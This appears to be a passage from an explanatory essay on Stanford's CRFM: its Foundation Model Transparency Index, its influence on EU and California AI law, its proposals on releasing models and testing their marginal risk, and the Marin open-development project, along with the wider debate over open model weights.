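Later editions addressed several of these objections. The team asked developers for reports, which reduced the risk of missing a document. In 2025 it left out nonprofit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of businesses, and it described the Index as a measure of companies. A developer that rents computers can now earn the point for energy use by naming the supplier that holds the figures. Lambert reviewed the new indicators before the team adopted them. But releasing a model's weights still earns only one point, so the Index remains a poor guide to how much of a model researchers can examine.

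The 2025 scores count against the prediction about large companies, since Writer and AI21 Labs outscored Google, Amazon and Meta. The worry about companies optimizing for the score has more support, since nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the team's sample answers. Some of those answers were still informative. IBM disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data, and Writer was the only other company to give a total cost.

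A more basic objection is that disclosure doesn't necessarily change how companies behave. A company that reports very low wages for data workers can earn the same point as one that reports generous wages. Bommasani and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2023, writing that organizations often keep bad practices unless the public or governments pressure them to change. EleutherAI replied that the team had listed the objection and then ignored it.

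The team's best answer is an earlier audit of face recognition by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, a second audit found that all three companies had greatly reduced the gap, while two systems not covered by the first audit still had large gaps. This is good evidence that public measurement can change a product. But the auditors measured the harm itself, whereas the Index measures only what companies say about their work.

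Bommasani and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 2024. Companies new to the Index scored on average just one point lower than those it had covered before. The comparison is weak because the team had asked both groups for the same reports, but it provides little evidence that an earlier score had made companies more open.

The 2025 results suggest that embarrassment has a limited effect on the largest developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Pressure from customers may work better. Some developers said in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency, and CIO Dive, a publication for corporate technology managers, told its readers that they had bargaining power. The four companies in the 2025 edition that sell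 mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers may have caused that difference, but four companies are too few to be sure.

### From scores to laws

CRFM never expected scores alone to be enough. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) advised governments to act where companies continued to withhold information from one edition to the next, and to use precise indicators to define what companies must disclose. When the 2025 scores came out, Stanford University (2025) stressed the "urgent need for policy interventions" on training data and environmental impact. Ten of the 13 companies had published none of the key information about their models' environmental impact.

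The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to give information to regulators and to businesses that build on their models, but requires little disclosure to the public. The main exception is that every developer must publish a summary of its training data. The rules for foundation models took effect in August 2025, with penalties to follow a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply and encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. Seven of the companies in the 2025 Index signed the whole code, and xAI signed part of it.

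Bommasani was one of the code's 13 authors, so CRFM had a documented part in how the Act works in practice. Its influence on the Act itself is less certain. Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 Index "was incorporated into" the Act's transparency requirements, without naming a provision. But the European Parliament's draft already included duties for foundation models in June 2023, four months before the first Index. The submission published by Stanford HAI noted at the time that the draft would have required developers to test their models on standard benchmarks and register them in a public database. Partnership on AI, Mozilla and Freedom House had also called for more transparency before the Index appeared. Some of the resemblance between the Index and the Act is therefore coincidence, or at least a shared concern. The law has also influenced the Index, because the team designed its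 2025 data indicators to match the EU's template for training-data summaries.

The evidence is stronger in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill and asked a group of academics for advice on the most advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. Bommasani was its first author, Fei-Fei Li was one of three leaders, and Liang and Alexander Wan were among the co-authors. It recommended more public disclosure, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. The next month State Senator Scott Wiener added disclosure requirements to a pending bill and credited the report. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

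The Act's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and they must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The Act covers much less than the Index and does not require companies to disclose what they pay data workers, how much energy training uses or which industries use their models. A separate California law covers training data.

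CRFM's people and their co-authors from other institutions had a traceable influence on the California law through the advice they wrote. This doesn't show that the Index's scores persuaded legislators. The next edition of the Index will be a clearer test of the laws' own effect. Wan and colleagues expect the EU's compulsory summaries to raise scores on training data, because most companies have disclosed almost nothing about it in three rounds of voluntary disclosure.

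## Why CRFM favors open models, and how far

A company can publish its training costs, energy use and safety tests without letting anyone else experiment on its model. Researchers who want to retrain a model or look for flaws its developer missed need the model and often its data and code. CRFM's researchers have long argued for that access. Their first detailed proposal included restrictions, but the center's own model-building project later omitted them.

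### The review board of 2022

In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues objected in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that each developer was setting its own release policy. Meta and EleutherAI released models broadly, OpenAI offered the public an online service, and Google published papers about its largest models but did not release them. They warned that one careless release could harm everyone, and that developers who did not share their experience would each have to discover the same problems.

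The proposal dealt with research access, not products. It treated release as a series of choices. A developer could run a test on a researcher's behalf, offer an online service, hand over the weights (the model's trained parameters), or provide the code and data for building a new model. Access would widen in stages, from trusted colleagues to approved applicants and then the public. Each stage would depend on conditions such as passing a safety test and allowing time for outside analysis.

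A review board would advise on individual cases. A researcher would submit two or three pages describing the project, the access it needed and its possible harms. At least three reviewers, including one from the developer, would assess the proposal, and the board would recommend a decision. The developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would know. The board would therefore rely on publicity to influence developers, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does.

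Liang and colleagues warned that openly releasing every model might become unacceptable later, even if it was acceptable in 2022. They called for "democratization", by which they meant making decisions collectively rather than giving everyone a copy.

The middle stage of this plan relies on approved researchers keeping the weights to themselves. Meta shared LLaMA 1 with approved researchers in 2023, and the weights were soon circulating publicly. To avoid this problem, Liang and colleagues had suggested letting researchers work with the weights on machines that the developer controls. Without that precaution, weights given to a large group of researchers may become available to everyone.

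### The 2024 test of marginal risk

Two years later, the center's researchers shifted their focus from who should decide to what evidence a decision needs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defined an open model as one whose weights are widely available, whether or not its data and code are public. Its 25 authors included Liang and people who worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release or host open models.

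"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" identifies five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people can access open models. Users can customize them more deeply, and can run them on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. Once the developer releases a model, it can't withdraw access, and it can't monitor or control how people use the model.

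The same properties of open models produce both benefits and risks. A hospital can adapt an open model to patient records without sharing them, and a researcher can repeat an experiment years later because no company can retire the model. But a user who can retrain a model can also train away its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues noted that customers have also removed safeguards from closed models whose developers allow further training.

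They also hoped customization would reduce homogenization, since thousands of adapted models should behave less uniformly than one closed model. The pymetrics hiring study is a reason for caution, because applicants' results were correlated even though each client had its own model.

To assess misuse, Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring marginal risk, the extra risk that an open model adds to what closed models and older tools such as web search already allow. Their test has six steps. One of their own cases is the automated search for software flaws, to which the test applies roughly as follows:

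| Step | The search for software flaws |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | An attacker downloads a model and uses it to find weaknesses in other people's software |
| Establish the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, such as programs that feed software random inputs until it crashes |
| Establish the existing defenses | Software owners run the same tools and repair what they find |
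| Look for evidence of marginal risk | There was little evidence in early 2024 that open models gave attackers much more |
| Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the models too |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Models may improve quickly, and owners may be slow with repairs |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in this case to be low. They were more worried about fake sexual images of real people, where open image generators had made abuse easier and defenses were weak. Across seven kinds of misuse, they found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk.

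The test organizes the evidence but doesn't determine who has to provide it, so people can draw opposite conclusions from the 2024 survey. A lack of evidence for a risk doesn't show that a release is safe. Those who think models should be open unless proven dangerous will read the survey as a reason to keep releasing them, while those who think a developer should first show that a release is safe will read it as a reason to wait.

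### Open weights, open source and open development

The 2024 definition of openness was convenient for studying misuse, because an attacker mostly needs the weights, but scientists need more than that. For example, Kapoor and colleagues noted that a researcher has to compare a model with its data to learn whether it amplifies the biases in that data. Liang made the same distinction when speaking to Air Street Press in *percy liang on truly open ai*. He called Llama 3 and Mixtral "open-weight models" and reserved "open-source" for models that come with full information about their data and code.

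*Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes Marin, the model-building project that began at CRFM, as an "open lab" that would extend openness beyond the model itself to the entire scientific process behind it.

| | What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The trained parameters | Run, adapt and probe the finished model | Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI |
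| Open source | Weights, code and full information about the training data | Trace behavior to its source, or rebuild the model if they have the chips | Olmo 2 |
| Open development | All of that, plus plans, logs and failed experiments as the work proceeds | Criticize decisions before the results are in, and contribute | Marin |

Stanford HAI made the case for open source in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (August 2026), an article by Shana Lynch based on an interview with James Landay, the institute's director. Landay called releasing only the weights "open distribution", since outsiders still can't see what went into the model. He said HAI's standard was the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires code, tools and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it.

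Landay speaks for HAI, CRFM's parent. The article takes a position close to Liang's, but it mentions neither him nor CRFM and isn't a statement of CRFM policy. Marin publishes its failed experiments and works in public view, which HAI's standard doesn't call for.

### What Marin has shown

Marin is the best available test of whether open development can work at a large scale. Liang and research engineer David Hall started it at Stanford in 2024. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports that Marin's first model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests.

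The second, Marin 32B, was more instructive because its training went badly. Hall oversaw the run with only one full-time position on the project and chips that other users could reclaim at any moment. According to Marin's retrospective, the training loss, which measures the model's errors in predicting text, became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and the team had to change the architecture partway through. Near the end, the team found that a stored mathematics dataset had contaminated the training data and that poor shuffling had distorted the loss. It fixed both problems and repeated the final stage. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the finished model beat Olmo 2 32B, previously the best fully open-source model of its kind, on 32 of 42 tests.

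Other teams can use this record to avoid the same mistakes. They could have learned almost nothing about the shuffling problem from the finished weights alone.

By then, Hall wrote, the project at Stanford had "more or less exhausted" what one full-time person could do with borrowed infrastructure. In 2025 it joined Open Athena, a nonprofit founded the year before to bring advanced AI to academia, and its full-time staff grew from one to ten. Open Athena now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. The move is consistent with Liang's statement in Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022) that a mission of CRFM's scale shouldn't be "restricted only to Stanford". It also makes Marin's recent results better evidence of what a well-funded nonprofit with university roots can do than of what a university can do alone.

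#### The 535-billion-parameter run

Marin's largest model finished pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text and code, on November 5, 2026. It has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion per token, or piece of text, because it sends each token to a few of its many specialized parts. It trained on 18 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, puts its training at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, some 20 times as many as for Snowball, a smaller Marin model from the same year.

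The run used 768 NVIDIA GB200 chips, and *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) put the planned training time at about 80 days. Ignoring differences between chips, the same work would take about 42 years on the four GPUs that a typical academic can use. In practice, four ordinary research GPUs couldn't train the model, because its parameters alone would take up more than a terabyte of memory at the usual two bytes each.

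Before each big run, the team publishes a forecast of the loss. This practice, called preregistration, prevents a lab from claiming afterwards that it expected the result. The team forecast a loss of 2.252 for an earlier model with 129 billion parameters, and the model did slightly better (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). A loss of 2.252 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from nine or ten equally likely ones. Dial reports that both this run and Snowball's landed within 1 percent of their targets. Those are good forecasts, although loss falls slowly as models grow, so a 1 percent difference can represent a fair amount of computing power.

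The team extrapolated from experiments 300 times smaller to predict the 535-billion-parameter model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring how well a model predicts language. On September 3, about two weeks after the run started, Hall reported that it was "lining up with our predictions". That early report doesn't show whether the finished model met the forecast.

Even the final score will be a one-sided test. Open Athena, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), called the forecast a lower bound because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. The team then changed the data mixture partway through. A score worse than the forecast would count against the team's method, but a better one could come from an accurate forecast or the later improvements.

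#### How far behind, and who takes part

Snowball, which has 67 billion parameters, gives a better idea of how Marin's models compare with others in use. Feuer (2026) estimated in *Post-Training in the Open* that it was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Its average rank on the team's benchmarks (lower is better) was 8.13, against 8.93 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

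Data is one reason for the lag. After pretraining, developers improve a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and Feuer says very little good public data exists for this. Other new labs buy private datasets, which a project committed to openness can't publish. The supply of open pretraining data is much better. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) lists 152 open datasets with about 25 trillion tokens, but most of this data comes from a handful of labs. If those labs stopped publishing their data, the loss would quickly affect Marin.

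Outsiders have been slow to join in. According to Feuer, the Snowball release was the first to which researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena made substantial contributions, about two years after the project began. One of them, Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, trained versions of Snowball that were better at using the command line. Marin has shown that a small team can build capable models in public, but there is less evidence so far that many people will build them together.

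Private donors provided the chips. Google's research program supplied them for the earlier models, and the foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, paid for the 2026 run. NVIDIA benefits when open models spread because it sells the hardware people use to run them. CRFM had advocated public compute since 2021, and NAIRR now provides it on a modest scale, but private money funded CRFM's most ambitious test.

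### The case against open weights

The objection to open weights starts from the fact that a developer cannot undo a mistaken release, whereas one that wrongly keeps a model closed can release it a year later, having lost a year of research and competition. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open release is "irreversible" and that users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. When the possible harm is severe enough, even a small chance of it can justify waiting.

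Tests before release may also understate what a model will eventually do. Varma's work on Snowball is a harmless example of outsiders giving a released model abilities that its developer had not given it. People with worse intentions can do the same and keep improving an old model as better methods appear. The developer of a closed model can respond with new restrictions.

Measuring marginal risk has a weakness when models arrive in quick succession. If each new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, each adds little to what an attacker could already download and so passes the test, yet the total increase after ten releases could be very large. Comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date would reveal that increase, but a developer still wouldn't know whether withholding the tenth model would do any good once the ninth was public.

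By 2026 this problem had become real. Two open-weight models, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, had come close to the best American models. The US government had become more worried about cybersecurity. It had temporarily forced Anthropic to take two of its most advanced models offline and was considering similar scrutiny of Chinese open models. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies responded with an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights.

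Both supporters and critics of open models can cite the Anthropic order. Landay took it as a warning about closed models, because a government or a company can cut off everyone who depends on one. But the order worked only because Anthropic still controlled the models, and no order could withdraw every copy of Kimi K3. A US ban would mostly restrict law-abiding companies and universities, while an attacker could use a copy from elsewhere.

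Landay's other security argument was that closed models can be breached and can fail in ways outsiders don't detect. This is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it doesn't change the fact that an open model can't be recalled once it's released. Publishing the training data doesn't solve this either, though it helps researchers find out why a model is dangerous.

CRFM's stronger reply comes from its 2024 test of what a particular model adds to a particular threat. By that standard, releasing Snowball is easy to defend, since more capable models could already be downloaded. But this defense depends on Marin being behind, and Hall says the team aims to get "as close to the frontier as we could". Open development would also make any later restraint harder, because Marin publishes how it builds its models in far more detail than any paper does. Liang and colleagues observed in 2022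 that a sufficiently detailed account of how to build a model can be equivalent to releasing it, at least for groups with the money to follow it.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Controlled experiments could answer part of the question. Researchers could give comparable groups the same simulated task, such as breaking into a test network, and let one group use older tools, another a monitored closed model and a third an open model stripped of its safeguards. If the third group did no better than the others, the case for restricting the open model would be weak. If it did much better, and defenders with the same model couldn't keep up, the case for release would be much weaker. The results would hold only for the models tested, so researchers would have to repeat the experiments as models improved. The early 2024 judgment about software flaws is an obvious one to retest.

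Investigations of real attacks would also help if they established which model the attackers used and whether another would have worked equally well. Safeguards that withstood determined attempts to remove them by retraining the model would eliminate one of the main objections to open weights.

Advocates of full openness need to show what the extra disclosure makes possible. The most persuasive evidence would be discoveries about safety or bias that researchers made with Marin's data and logs and could not have made with Kimi K3's weights. Marin already forecasts a model's loss before training begins. It could forecast dangerous abilities in the same way and state in advance the level at which it would withhold the weights.
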